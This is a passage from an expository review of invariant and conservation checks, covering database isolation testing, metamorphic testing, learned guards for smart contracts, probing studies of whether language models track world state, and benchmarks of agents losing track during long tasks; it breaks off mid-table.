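*Efficient Black-box Checking of Snapshot Isolation in Databases* (2023) presents a later tool, PolySI, which caught violations in all 2,477 recorded histories known to contain them. These histories came from just four releases of three databases, and many of the violations may share a cause, so the result isn't a detection rate for database faults in general. PolySI's more impressive result was finding new violations in then-recent releases of Dgraph, MariaDB Galera and YugabyteDB. In Galera, two transactions read the same value and then both overwrote it, so one update was lost. The Galera team confirmed the problem and removed the claim of snapshot isolation from its documentation, years after the bank test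 had first contradicted that claim.

### When a full replay finds more

*TigerBeetle 0.16.11* (Kingsbury, 2025) describes a more demanding test of TigerBeetle, a database designed for accounting. TigerBeetle gives every operation a timestamp, so the order is known. Kingsbury's team wrote a model of the database in more than 1,600 lines of code and replayed each operation through it in timestamp order. They then compared almost every response from the database, including error codes, with the model's.

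The replay showed that TigerBeetle sometimes left out results when a client searched for transfers by two properties at once. One search returned a single transfer instead of the nine the model predicted. A check on totals would have missed this fault, because the missing transfers were still in the database and the balances were right. TigerBeetle's developers had four automated testing programs that tested searches by property, but none had found the fault. Two never combined two properties, and the other two generated records so regular that the faulty code never ran.

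But a full model amounts to writing much of the program a second time. The bank test needs one addition.

### Programs that calculate

Many programs don't keep accounts but produce a number that nobody knows in advance. Metamorphic testing gets round this by running the program twice on related inputs and checking that the outputs are related as they should be. For sines, one such relation is

sin(π − x) = sin x

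A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 can check a sine program by running it on 1.2 and on π − 1.2 (about 1.942). The two answers should agree.

To see what this can detect, suppose someone plants four faults in a sine program. The correct answer for both inputs is 0.932.

| Planted fault | Answer for 1.2 | Answer for π − 1.2 | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the cosine | 0.362 | −0.362 | No |
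| Uses the approximation x − x³/6 | 0.912 | 0.722 | No |
| Returns twice the sine | 1.864 | 1.864 | Yes |
| Returns the sine of 3x | −0.443 | −0.443 | Yes |

The relation catches two of the four faults. A second relation, sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1, catches the doubled sine, because the sum comes to 4. The last fault, which computes sin 3x, satisfies both relations for every x because sin 3x has the same symmetries as sin x. Checking one known value would expose it, since the sine of π/2 is 1 and the faulty program returns −1.

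A second relation helps only if it can detect a fault that the first one misses. Relations that sin 3x also satisfies would not reveal the last fault, no matter how many were checked.

A correct program may fail an exact comparison. Computers usually store numbers to about sixteen significant digits, so the stored value of π is slightly inexact and the two sines may differ in the last digit. The tester has to allow a small difference.

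Scientific programs have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a program simulates gas in a sealed box by dividing the box into a million cells and moving some gas between neighbouring cells at each time step. The total mass should never change, but each addition can introduce a relative rounding error of about 10⁻¹⁶, so a sum over a million cells could be off by about one part in 10¹⁰ at worst. With a tolerance of one part in 10⁹, the check will ignore rounding in the sum but still catch a bug that loses a millionth of the gas in each step, and it will do so at the first step.

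To catch slower losses, the tester has to compare each step's total with the opening total as well as with the previous step's. Rounding errors can also build up over a long run, so the tolerance may have to grow with the number of steps.

As with transfers between accounts, the total stays right even if the gas moves at half the proper speed.

Energy is harder to check than mass because many standard numerical methods conserve it only approximately. A tester can check how the energy imbalance changes as the time step gets shorter. If the method's error is proportional to the square of the step, halving the step should cut the imbalance to about a quarter. If the imbalance hardly changes, the cause is probably a bug rather than the approximation.

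### Rules learned from past runs

In all these cases, a person who understood the system wrote the rule. Daikon tries to find rules automatically. *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) calls it the best-known tool of its kind. Daikon records the values of a program's variables at the start and end of each function over many runs. It checks these values against a long list of possible rules, such as "x never changes", "x is less than y" or "y is always twice x plus 1". It discards every rule that any observation contradicts and reports the rest.

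Some rules fit the data only because there were few observations. Suppose a variable x ranges over 100 whole numbers, including zero, and Daikon has never seen it equal zero. If all the values were equally likely, three observations would all be nonzero 97% of the time, so they would be weak evidence for the rule "x is never zero". Five hundred observations would all be nonzero less than 1% of the time. Daikon calculates a probability like this and reports the rule only if coincidence is unlikely enough.

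But a tool like Daikon can't distinguish rules that must hold from patterns that have merely held so far. From two months of the canned-drink shop's records, it might learn that the storeroom and the machine together hold all the cans, that cash never falls below zero, that every purchase is of 24 cans and that daily sales never exceed 31. Only the first two must hold, and the first hot weekend may push sales above 31. More data helps only if it includes the exceptions. If the recorded runs contain a persistent fault, the tool may also learn that fault as a rule.

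### Guards against theft

Ethereum, a public blockchain, gives researchers an unusual chance to measure how well learned rules work. It runs smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money. Every past transaction is public, including thefts. Developers can also build a rule into a contract as a guard, which cancels any transaction that breaks the rule.

Chen, Liu and colleagues built Trace2Inv, a tool that learns such guards from a contract's history (*Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts (Extended Version)*, 2024). They began with 23 templates collected from research papers, security audits and existing contracts. A template might be "nobody may withdraw more than v at once". Trace2Inv fills in v from past transactions, for example with the largest withdrawal so far.

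Chen and colleagues tested Trace2Inv on 42 contracts that had been exploited in 27 attacks, with losses of more than $2 billion. For each contract, Trace2Inv derived guards from 70% of the transactions before the attack. The researchers used the remaining 30% to count false alarms, then checked whether the guards would have stopped the attack. Since a contract's code is public, they also examined whether an attacker who knew about the guard could have adjusted the attack and still made a similar profit.

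| Guard | Attacks blocked, of 27 | False alarms | Blocked attacks that would still work after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the computing budget when a function starts | 18 | 2.4% | 17 |
| Limit on values that determine a payment | 18 | 1.6% | 6 |
| Limit on the amount withdrawn | 17 | 0.4% | 5 |
| Limit on the computing a function uses | 15 | 2.6% | 0 |
| Only users may call the contract, not other programs | 15 | 0.2% | 0 |
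| No deposit and withdrawal by the same user in one block of transactions | 11 | 0% | 1 |
| Best combination for blocking attacks | 23 | 3.99% | 3 |
| Best combination with under 1% false alarms | 20 | 0.28% | 2 |

The best single guards blocked 18 attacks, but one of them would be nearly useless against a thief who knew about it, because the thief could set a smaller computing budget. The guards that were hardest to get around blocked something the attack needed. In 17 of the 27 cases, the thief used a flash loan, which lets anyone borrow an enormous sum as long as they repay it within the same transaction. A guard that forces the thief to split the attack over several transactions therefore also makes the flash loan unusable.

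The combination that blocked 23 attacks raised false alarms on nearly 4% of ordinary transactions. The other blocked 20 attacks and had a false alarm rate of 0.28%, or about 28 for every 10,000 legitimate transactions. Attacks are so rare that most alarms are false even at this lower rate. Both combinations rely on the rule that only users may call the contract, and Chen and colleagues expected a planned change to Ethereum to make that rule easy to evade.

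Most of these guards are learned limits, not true invariants. The worst were a cap on the total amount that users could borrow from a contract, which blocked 12.6% of legitimate transactions on average, and a fixed range for prices, which blocked 22.3%. Borrowing grows and prices move, so the past extremes reflected only the period in which they were observed.

InvCon+, a successor to a tool that applied Daikon to smart contracts, had a much worse version of this problem. It learned an average of 2,054 rules per contract, compared with 12 for Trace2Inv's low-alarm combination. Although InvCon+ had verified its rules against earlier transactions, applying all the rules to later transactions would have stopped three attacks but blocked 73.55% of legitimate transactions.

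Two transactions that Trace2Inv seemed to have flagged wrongly turned out to be thefts that nobody had reported when Chen and colleagues assembled their data.

Bobadilla and colleagues tested how well people could write rules by hand when they knew how each attack had worked. For each contract, two researchers spent up to eight hours trying to write a rule that would have stopped the theft. They produced 28 rules, and in replays each one stopped both the original attack and a reconstruction of it. But they kept only rules that worked, and they failed to write one for another 25 attacks, so their success rate was about half.

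They also replayed 108,637 earlier transactions to see how the rules would have affected ordinary users, and 98.3% went through unchanged. That figure is high largely because two busy contracts account for 93% of the transactions and had only four changed outcomes between them. In the other contracts, the rules changed the outcome of about 19% of transactions. Some of those were earlier thefts or misuse, but about 12% were legitimate. For example, one rule let only a contract's governing account call a certain function. It blocked 88 of 93 past calls, all from a program that did the contract's routine maintenance.

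Six of the 28 rules concern ledgers, token supply and conservation. The largest theft, from a token called BeautyChain in 2018, shows how a conservation check could miss a fault. The attacker used the contract to send 2²⁵⁵ tokens to each of two accounts. The contract multiplied 2 by 2²⁵⁵ to get the total cost, but its numbers wrap round to zero at 2²⁵⁶, so it calculated a cost of zero and created the tokens from nothing. A check that added up all the balances with the same arithmetic would also have wrapped round and found the total unchanged. The researchers' rule instead rejects any amount large enough to make the cost wrap round.

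Automatic tools did poorly on the same attacks. Bobadilla and colleagues tried InvCon, InvCon+ and FLAMES, which uses a language model trained on rules from existing contracts. FLAMES found 2 of the 28 rules, and the other two tools found none. The comparison was strict, since a tool got credit only for finding the researchers' own rule, even if a different one might have stopped the same theft. Still, even Trace2Inv, which had the strongest result for learned guards, depended on templates that people had written.

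### What carries over to agents

The bank test needs no expected outputs, so a tester can run much the same test on an agent without solving the task first. The agent makes hundreds of random transfers or stock movements in a simulated shop, and the tester checks the totals. Elle's approach to test data also works for agents. If every parcel has its own number and the agent adds lines to its notes instead of overwriting them, the tester can use the notes to find swaps and impossible sequences of events that wouldn't show in a list of current totals.

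The volume of these software tests is harder to reproduce with an agent. The Dgraph fault appeared after tens of thousands of logged entries, whereas an agent repairing software may take forty or fifty steps, each requiring time and money. A rare error has few chances to appear in a short run, so a tester would need many runs before a clean record was good evidence that the agent tracks state reliably.

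The biggest difference between a database and an agent is that a tester can read the database's exact state. One query returns every balance as a number, without changing any of them. An agent's beliefs are scattered over its messages, notes and actions, often in phrases such as "most of the stock has arrived". The tester has to turn these into numbers before running any check, and may introduce errors. Asking the agent for a full list only partly solves this, because the agent may recalculate the figures to answer. The list can then be correct even though the agent placed its last three orders using a wrong count.

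## Do language models hold a running record of the world?

If the language model inside an agent kept a running record of the world and updated it after every event, a tester who could read that record could run the checks on it directly, instead of piecing together the agent's believed state from messages and notes. Researchers have been looking for such a record for several years, mostly with probes.

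### How a probe works

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact from those numbers, such as whether an apple is in a certain box.

To train a probe, a researcher runs many short stories through the model, saves the activations at a chosen token and labels each story with the right answer. In the simplest design, the probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the sum is above zero. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the probe's weights until the outputs match the labels as often as possible. The researcher then tests the probe on new stories.

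Training a probe requires these ground-truth labels because nobody knows in advance which pattern of numbers in the model corresponds to an apple in a box. Researchers usually get the labels from the program that generated the stories. Once trained, the probe can work on new stories without labels, but it may fail on material unlike its training stories. To train a probe for an agent that does a shop's bookkeeping, somebody would first have to label many similar runs.

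A probe can accurately predict a fact from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that fact. The probe may be computing the fact from simpler information in the activations, so researchers keep the probe simple and train the same probe on a model with random weights for comparison. The activations may also encode the fact without it affecting the model's answers. Researchers test for this by altering the activations and checking whether the answers change.

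### Early evidence

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, probed the language models T5 and BART. One set of stories described seven beakers of coloured liquid, then gave instructions to pour, drain or mix them. A probe on T5 gave the right contents for 75.5% of the beakers, but got all seven right only 14.3% of the time. A probe on a model with random weights was right for 64.9% of individual beakers.

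The researchers also took two stories in which different beakers had been drained, and copied the activations for the drained beaker in one story into the other. If the model used this information, it should now have treated both beakers as empty. T5's next instruction was consistent with both being empty 75% of the time, compared with 38% and 29% for the two unaltered stories.

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, found a weakness in this evidence. In 62.7% of cases, the beaker's contents were the same as at the start, so a probe could succeed by reading the opening description. In another 24.9%, the beaker ended up empty, which a probe could infer from an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker". The probe was right in 86.8% of these easy cases but in only 3.1% of the rest. The copying experiment always used a drained beaker, so it may show only that the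 word "drain" affects the activations.

Board games gave clearer results. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues, 2024) reports that another group trained a model on records of Othello games and could recover the position of the pieces from its activations. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) used ordinary prompts instead of probing activations. With a suitable move notation and enough training games, its models could track the pieces and predict legal moves with high accuracy. But these models learned only from game records, and as Kim and Schuster point out, the results don't show whether language models track changes described in ordinary language.

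### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster designed a test with fewer shortcuts. A typical story begins by listing the contents of seven boxes, including an apple in Box 0, a peach in Box 1, and a clock and a jar in Box 2. Someone then puts a watch into Box 1, removes the jar from Box 2 and moves the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The model has to complete the sentence "Box 1 contains the", and the right answer is the peach, the watch and the apple.

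Each of their stories has twelve changes, and they ask about all seven boxes at the start and after each change, for a total of 91 questions per story. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the starting contents. GPT-3.5 followed the changes, but its accuracy fell as more of them affected the same box. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) later found that models with extra training on program code generally did better.

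A right answer doesn't show how the model reached it. The model may have updated a record of all seven boxes after every sentence, or it may have searched the text for Box 1 only after it was asked about that box.

### Gathering the facts when the question comes

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested these two possibilities on Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, three models from 2023 and 2024. They ran most of their experiments on CodeLlama-13B and checked the main findings on Llama-3.1-70B.

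They trained two sets of probes on the activations at the last word of the question, the "the" in "Box 1 contains the". The global probes were trained to predict which box each object was in, or that it was in none. The local probes were trained to predict only whether each object was in the box named in the question. If the model held a running record of the world, both sets should have succeeded.

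For objects the story mentioned, the global probes stayed below 30% accuracy, compared with about 12% for guessing. The local probes reached nearly 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. A third set of probes could identify which objects the story had mentioned, so some information about the whole story was present, but it wasn't organised by box.

The figure of 90% is less impressive than it sounds. Most of the objects in a story are not in the box in question, so a probe that always answered no would also score well. Tang and colleagues therefore report two further measures. Recall is the share of objects in the box that the probes found, and precision is the share of objects the probes placed in the box that were really there. These are the results for CodeLlama-13B at three points in the text:

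| Where the probes read the activations | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in an instruction | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Last word of the question | 89% | 63% | 57% |

Accuracy hardly differs between the first and last rows, but recall and precision are much higher at the end of the question. So the model seems to assemble a box's contents only after the question has named the box.

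The model could still apply the changes in order at that point, with early layers handling the first change and later layers the next. If so, probes for the box's earlier contents should work best in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues found no such pattern in either CodeLlama-13B or Llama-3.1-70B, and concluded that the models combine all the relevant sentences in parallel.

A simple probe on the activations at one word could miss a record that was spread over many words or stored in a more complicated form. The models were also not very good at the task in the format used for the probes, which gave no worked examples. CodeLlama-13B got at most 29% of non-empty boxes completely right for any number of changes, and Llama-3.1-70B got between 26% and 56% of all boxes right. A model that performed better might keep a better record. But the test of earlier contents used only stories that the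 models had answered correctly, so its results don't only reflect the models' failures at the task.

### Models that combine changes step by step

Some small models do process changes in a structured way. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, a 2025 paper, studies models trained on permutations, which are reorderings of a set of objects. Carrying out two reorderings in a row is equivalent to carrying out a single combined one, and it doesn't matter how the sequence is grouped:

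a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃)

A model can therefore combine neighbouring pairs of reorderings in one layer, pairs of those results in the next, and so on. Eight reorderings take three layers to combine into a single reordering that turns the starting arrangement directly into the final one.

Fagnou and colleagues prove that if each layer can connect only states that depend directly on each other, a model needs at least log₂(n + 1) layers to follow a chain of n changes. A chain of 15 changes therefore needs at least four layers. In their tests on chains of up to 15 changes, models with one, two and three layers reached about 50%, 78% and 91% accuracy, and it took four or five layers to get everything right.

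Tang and colleagues suspect that their models behave differently because the boxes stories name each object whenever it moves. The last sentence about the apple gives its current place, so a model can find the apple without following its earlier moves. An instruction to swap the contents of two places would prevent this, because the model would need to know what was in them.

Kim and Schuster tested a version of this harder task in which instructions move the contents of one box to another without naming them. GPT-3.5 could still track the contents to some extent, but its accuracy quickly approached that of a random baseline as the number of changes grew.

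### Objects removed from every box

Tang and colleagues first examined how the models handle one kind of change, putting an object into a box. The models link the object to the box number, and when asked about that box, they find the matching link and copy the object into their answer. They treat the opening description in much the same way.

Models handle removal differently. Tang and colleagues compared stories with and without a sentence that removed an object from a box. As expected, the sentence made the object a less likely answer than the others in the story when the question was about that box. It had a similar but weaker effect when the question was about a different box. They found the same pattern in most of the models they tried from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families.

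Tang and colleagues then looked for a "remove tag", a pattern in the activations that marks an object as removed. Probes could read a tag at both the object's name and the box number, and did so more accurately at the box number. But when they erased the tag at the box number, the model's answers about the removed object didn't change. When they erased it at the object's name, in the early layers, the model listed the object again.

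The tag that mattered was attached to the object regardless of which box it was in, so the model in effect marked the jar as gone from everywhere, not just from Box 2. The standard boxes task can't reveal this because it has only one object of each kind, and removing that object from everywhere gives the right answer.

Tang and colleagues predicted that the models would fail on three kinds of story where the difference matters:

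- **Impossible removal:** a hat is in Box 3, and an instruction removes the hat from Box 0.
- **Two of a kind:** there is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and an instruction removes the one in Box 0.
- **Return:** someone removes a peach from Box 1 and then puts it into Box 0.

In each case, the box in question should still contain the object. They tested 300 stories of each kind and counted how often the model left the object out. They then tried to repair the failures by erasing the remove tag in a single layer.

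| Story | Object left out, CodeLlama-13B | Object left out, Llama-3.1-70B | Failures repaired, CodeLlama-13B | Failures repaired, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible removal | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two of a kind | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Return | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The predictions held well for CodeLlama-13B, but Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed on returned objects, and its 50% repair rate there comes from only a few stories. The first kind of story is also weaker evidence than the others, because a reader might reasonably take the instruction as a mistake and remove the hat from Box 3.

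The repair is a demonstration rather than a practical fix, because Tang and colleagues knew which stories had failed and report results from the layer that worked best. The repair was least successful for CodeLlama-13B on returned objects, where the model also has to work out which instruction came last.

A shop's records would contain many events like these, because customers return goods and two shelves may hold the same product. A test that leaves them out could make an agent's tracking look more reliable than it is.

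### What writing the steps down changes

The models in these experiments answered immediately. The task is easier for a model that first writes down the contents of the boxes after each instruction, because everything it writes becomes part of its input. For the next instruction, it only has to apply one change to the latest line, instead of working through the whole story. Writing out the steps therefore also gets around the model's limited number of layers.

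Tang and colleagues suggest another reason why writing helps, though they didn't test it. The remove tag at the box number became harder to read as a story accumulated instructions, and written steps shorten the text over which a model has to rely on such tags.

Agents commonly write reasoning and notes as they work, so the failure rates above don't show how often a current agent loses track of the state. But the experiments give testers a reason not to assume that an agent's notes summarise a complete, correct record inside the model. If a model works like those Tang and colleagues studied, its notes may be the only place where the whole state appears together.

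### Decoding a whole story

In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) tried to recover the state of the world after every sentence of a story. In the stories, four people walk between six rooms and pick up or put down three objects. If Mary picks up the milk and goes to the garden, the milk is in the garden too, although no sentence states this.

Liu took activations from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, at the end of each sentence. A decoder, a more elaborate kind of probe, identified from them where each person was and who held each object. A fixed rule then gave each object's location: a held object is wherever its holder is, and an object nobody holds stays where it was.

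The simplest decoder read each sentence's activations separately. Others linked successive states by choosing the sequence of states y₁, y₂, … with the highest total score. Leaving out a term for the starting state, the score is

Σ uₜ(yₜ) + Σ [A(yₜ₋₁, yₜ) + Bₜ(yₜ₋₁, yₜ)]

Here uₜ measures how well a state fits the activations at sentence t. A measures how common a change from one state to another is in general, and Bₜ measures how likely that change is given the activations at sentence t. A alone can represent that people usually stay where they are, but it can't distinguish a sentence about Mary walking to the garden from one about somebody else.

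| Decoder | Object locations correct | Stories with every location correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each sentence separately | 46.2% | 0.1% |
| Linked by A | 67.4% | 3.5% |
| Linked by A and Bₜ | 98.1% | 82.8% |

Linking successive states therefore greatly improves the decoding. A version that used only the sentences so far, and so could track a story as it unfolded, still reached 97.3%.

But Liu also ran the full decoder on the model's input embeddings, the numbers the model assigns to each token before any layer processes it. These contain no record of earlier sentences, yet the decoder reached 98.5% accuracy. It can evidently pick out the events from the words of each sentence and do the tracking itself, so its high accuracy is no evidence that Qwen2.5-7B keeps a running record.

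This kind of decoder would also be a poor basis for some invariant checks. Its fixed rule always puts a held object in the same room as its holder, so a check of that rule would pass even if the model's internal representations were inconsistent. To look for contradictions, a tester has to decode each fact separately.

### Judging a chessboard by its legal moves

Another approach is to ask the model to write out the whole state. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the first 5 to 50 moves of 10,000 real chess games and asked it to give the resulting position for each.

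Scoring an answer by the number of correct squares can be misleading. If the model leaves out a king, 63 of the 64 squares are still right, more than 98%, but the position makes no sense. Harang and colleagues instead compared the moves available on the two boards. They generated random sequences of four legal moves from GPT-4o's board and checked how many were also legal on the true board.

The average score fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest. A random board would score about 0.0008 even after five moves, so GPT-4o's boards clearly reflected something about the real position. In long games, however, its board rarely allowed the same moves as the real one. Harang and colleagues warn that the wording of the prompt can change such results considerably.

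Their test needs the true position and a complete set of rules. Both are easy to get in chess, because a program can replay the moves. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a newer benchmark built from ten million games, uses such replays to score a model's prediction of the complete position after every move. Few of an agent's tasks have rules as complete as those of chess. But some errors in a chess position are obvious without a replay, such as a missing white king or a second one.

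### Asking about every box

The boxes task allows a similar check. If a model answers each question by gathering facts about only one box, its answers about different boxes may be inconsistent. A tester could ask about all seven boxes, each in a fresh copy of the same conversation, and check that the answers put each object in exactly one place.

In the story above, the apple moves from Box 0 to Box 1. The table shows what would happen if the model overlooked that move in some of its answers.

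| Where the model overlooks the move | Answer for Box 0 | Answer for Box 1 | Times the apple appears | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Empty | Peach, watch, apple | 1 | Passes |
| Only when asked about Box 0 | Apple | Peach, watch, apple | 2 | Fails |
| Only when asked about Box 1 | Empty | Peach, watch | 0 | Fails |
| Both times | Apple | Peach, watch | 1 | Passes |

The check finds the error when the two answers disagree. Suppose the model overlooks the move in 20% of its answers, independently for each box. It will make one mistake in 32% of stories and two in 4%, so the check will catch about 89% of the stories with an error. If the same cause affects both answers, the check will catch fewer of these stories. A model that repeats the starting contents, as GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly did, would always pass the check on an object that had only moved.

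The failures that Tang and colleagues found should be easier to catch. When a model treats a returned peach as gone from everywhere, the peach appears in none of the seven answers. With two identical pills, the tester would have to count the pills instead of checking that each object appears once, and one pill should remain after the other is removed. In both cases, the tester needs to know from the story which objects should remain, but not where they are.

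Asking about each box separately is the better way to look for contradictions, because a model that lists all seven boxes in one answer can use its earlier entries to avoid listing the apple twice. The single list may be more accurate, though, since Kim and Schuster found that GPT models did better when they listed every box than when they answered about one at a time. That makes it the better choice for an agent's notes.

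No published study appears to have run this test. Kim and colleagues had models list all seven boxes, but scored each box separately against the right answer. Tang and colleagues tried a prompt whose worked examples listed every box, but scored only the box the model was asked about. Kim and Schuster asked Flan-T5 about each box separately after every change, so a researcher with answers like theirs could run the test just by counting how often each object appears.

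## How do agents lose track during long tasks?

Unlike the models in the boxes experiments, an agent can keep notes, reread tool results and query a database, but it can still lose track. Nobody has measured how often this happens overall, because each study counts something different, such as wrong totals, impossible actions in a plan or the first mistake in a failed run. But similar mistakes recur across the studies, and each kind calls for a different check.

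### Keeping a running total

In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models short problems about points. In one of them, Leo has 15 points, James 18 and Carol 15. Carol gives Leo 2 points, then Leo loses 2, and then 3 more. The model had to give Leo's final total, 12, as a single number in at most 16 tokens, so it had little room to write out the steps.

The main test had three to seven updates per problem, and a harder one had 10 to 100. These are the shares of correct answers for all 18 models together and for five of them:

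| Model | A single sum | 3–7 updates | 10–100 updates | 3–7 updates, with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 models | 85% | 32% | 4% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 100% | 93% | 15% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 82% | 14% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 65% | 6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 52% | 4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 64% | 0% | 1% | 32% |

Models that could do each individual sum still lost track of the total as updates accumulated. With 50 or more updates, no model got more than two problems in 20 right. But when the models wrote out their steps, 12 of the 18 solved every problem in the main test.

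Some of the low scores reflect the test format. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero in the main test because all its replies ran past the 16-token limit. With the same question and a 512-token limit, the last number in each reply was correct. About a fifth of all replies in the main test reached the limit.

Hou and colleagues also compared the results with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which scores how well models call tools. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Scores on the main test had a τ of 0.42 to 0.45 with the leaderboard's scores, so models that tracked totals better also tended to use tools better. But scores on single sums had a higher τ with the leaderboard, 0.69 to 0.74. With only 18 models, the difference could be chance, so the result doesn't show that state tracking in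 particular matters for using tools. A correct total also doesn't show whether a model kept a running total or worked it out only when asked, which the models that Tang and colleagues studied seem to do.

A conservation check can't be used when the model reports only one person's points. If the model reported everyone's points, they should add up to 48 minus the 5 that Leo lost, or 43. If it left out Leo's loss of 2, its total would be 45 and it would fail the check. If it left out Carol's gift, it would report 10 points for Leo and 15 for Carol, but it would still pass because the total would be 43.

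Checking sums can't reveal errors about swaps either. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) introduces a task in which three people swap what they are holding, which may be an apple, a banana or nothing. Without written reasoning, Llama 3 70B was right every time after one swap, 58% of the time after two, and at a rate close to chance after three. On a similar task about people changing places in a line, GPT-4o scored at least 96% for every number of swaps from one to ten.

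### Facts that change for no reason

Most events in a long task affect only a few things, so an agent has to leave most of its record unchanged after each event. Yang's doctoral dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), describes a test of whether ChatGPT could do that. The experiments date from 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models, but few studies have followed errors so closely from step to step.

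One test of ChatGPT used ten boxes and ten keys. Each step opened one box and took one key, and ChatGPT then had to list which boxes were open and which keys it had. Given two worked examples, it got 92% of the 20 facts right but the whole list right only 22% of the time. That is close to the 19% expected if each fact independently had a 92% chance of being right.

Longer histories made the lists less accurate. When Yang skipped the early steps and started the task from the state those steps would have produced, the share of fully correct lists rose from 22% to 46%. The boxes and keys were in the same state either way, so the number of steps caused many of the errors.

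Yang then compared successive lists and found that the growth in errors came mainly from facts that the latest step should have left unchanged. ChatGPT repeated some earlier mistakes and changed correct entries that no instruction had mentioned. Sometimes it changed a wrong entry back to the right one, also without instruction.

A continuity check is well suited to such errors. It is a conservation check on a single fact, which must stay the same until a logged event changes it. Suppose an agent lists the boxes after steps 4 and 5, and step 5 opens only Box 7:

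| Box | Listed after step 4 | Listed after step 5 | True state after step 5 | Continuity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Closed | Open | Open | Passes |
| 2 | Open | Closed | Open | Fails |
| 4 | Closed | Open | Open | Fails |
| 9 | Open | Open | Closed | Passes |

The tester can detect these errors without the column of true states. If no event touched Box 2, it can't have been open after step 4 and closed after step 5, so one of the entries must be wrong. The same reasoning applies to Box 4, although its earlier entry was the wrong one. As long as the log is complete, every failure of this check indicates a real error.

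The check misses the mistake about Box 9 because the agent repeats it consistently. The check might have caught it earlier if the agent had first listed the box as closed and then changed the entry for no reason. A count of open boxes would miss the mistakes about both Box 2 and Box 9, because they cancel out in the total.

Newer models can make similar mistakes. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict what a tool call will do, given a full description of the state before it. In one example, the description showed that a task was unfinished, but DeepSeek-V3.2 answered that it was already complete. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview invented an unmet condition, and MiniMax-M2.7 reported that the task didn't exist. A single example gives no error rate, but it shows that a model can contradict a fact in its own prompt.

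Hou and colleagues found more such errors in small models. In some of their problems, no update affected the person in question, so the right answer was the starting number. On questions about one person, nine models with at most about ten billion parameters got 86 of their 95 properly formatted answers wrong. GPT-5.2 made no mistakes on these problems.

A continuity check needs a log that includes changes the agent didn't ask for. *World of Workflows* (2026) asked models to predict how an action would change a company's records. The models predicted some side effects that didn't happen and missed others that did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, missed a change to the type of an expense line and wrongly predicted a change to an asset's display name. If the log contained only the agent's commands, the check would flag the agent's correct note of the new expense type as an error.

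An agent can also get an event wrong and then update its record correctly for that wrong event. *Debugging code world models* (2026) studied a model trained to follow a program line by line, writing out each command and the resulting values of the variables. On long programs that rearranged five items, most failures began when the model wrote a wrong command, which made every later state wrong too. Replaying the model's own commands could still produce matching states, so a tester would have to compare the commands with the original program to find the error.

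### Plans for a simulated kitchen

In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had six models write detailed plans for 100 cooking tasks. A program then carried out each plan in a simulated kitchen with 77 possible actions and 262 kinds of object, tracking the location and condition of every object. The program needed only the kitchen's starting state and rules for each action, not a correct plan for each recipe to compare against. People had to review and correct those rules.

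Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 17 error-free plans out of 100. GPT-5.4 wrote 13 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 11, while Llama 3.3 70B wrote none. Depending on the model, between 66 and 99 plans contained an action that was impossible at that point in the plan.

The most common impossible actions broke physical limits on the cook, who can hold only one object at a time. A plan might have the cook pick up an egg while still holding a bowl, or slice a lemon without first picking up the knife. Other plans contained actions that didn't fit the state of the kitchen, such as pouring from an empty container, opening a refrigerator that was already open, or taking an object from a place where it no longer was.

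Simple rules can catch these errors. A conservation check catches pouring from an empty jug if the tester adds a rule that amounts can't be negative, because the pour would leave less than nothing in the jug. Counting the objects in the cook's hand catches the cook holding both the egg and the bowl, if the tester sets a limit of one. An identity check catches the attempt to take an object from its old place, because the object can't be both there and in its new place.

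Many plans also contained what Lu and colleagues call latent failures, which don't stop the plan. For example, the cook slices raw chicken, then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Every action is possible, but the salad is unsafe. Each model produced between 29 and 56 plans with at least one latent failure. Such a plan can have the right quantities, objects and order, so the tester needs a separate rule about contamination.

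The models wrote these plans without seeing any results, whereas an agent usually gets a response after each action. Lu and colleagues tested what difference that makes for GPT-5.4, along with prompts that asked it to reason about each step in advance:

| How GPT-5.4 worked | Impossible actions per plan | Latent failures per plan |
|---|---|---|
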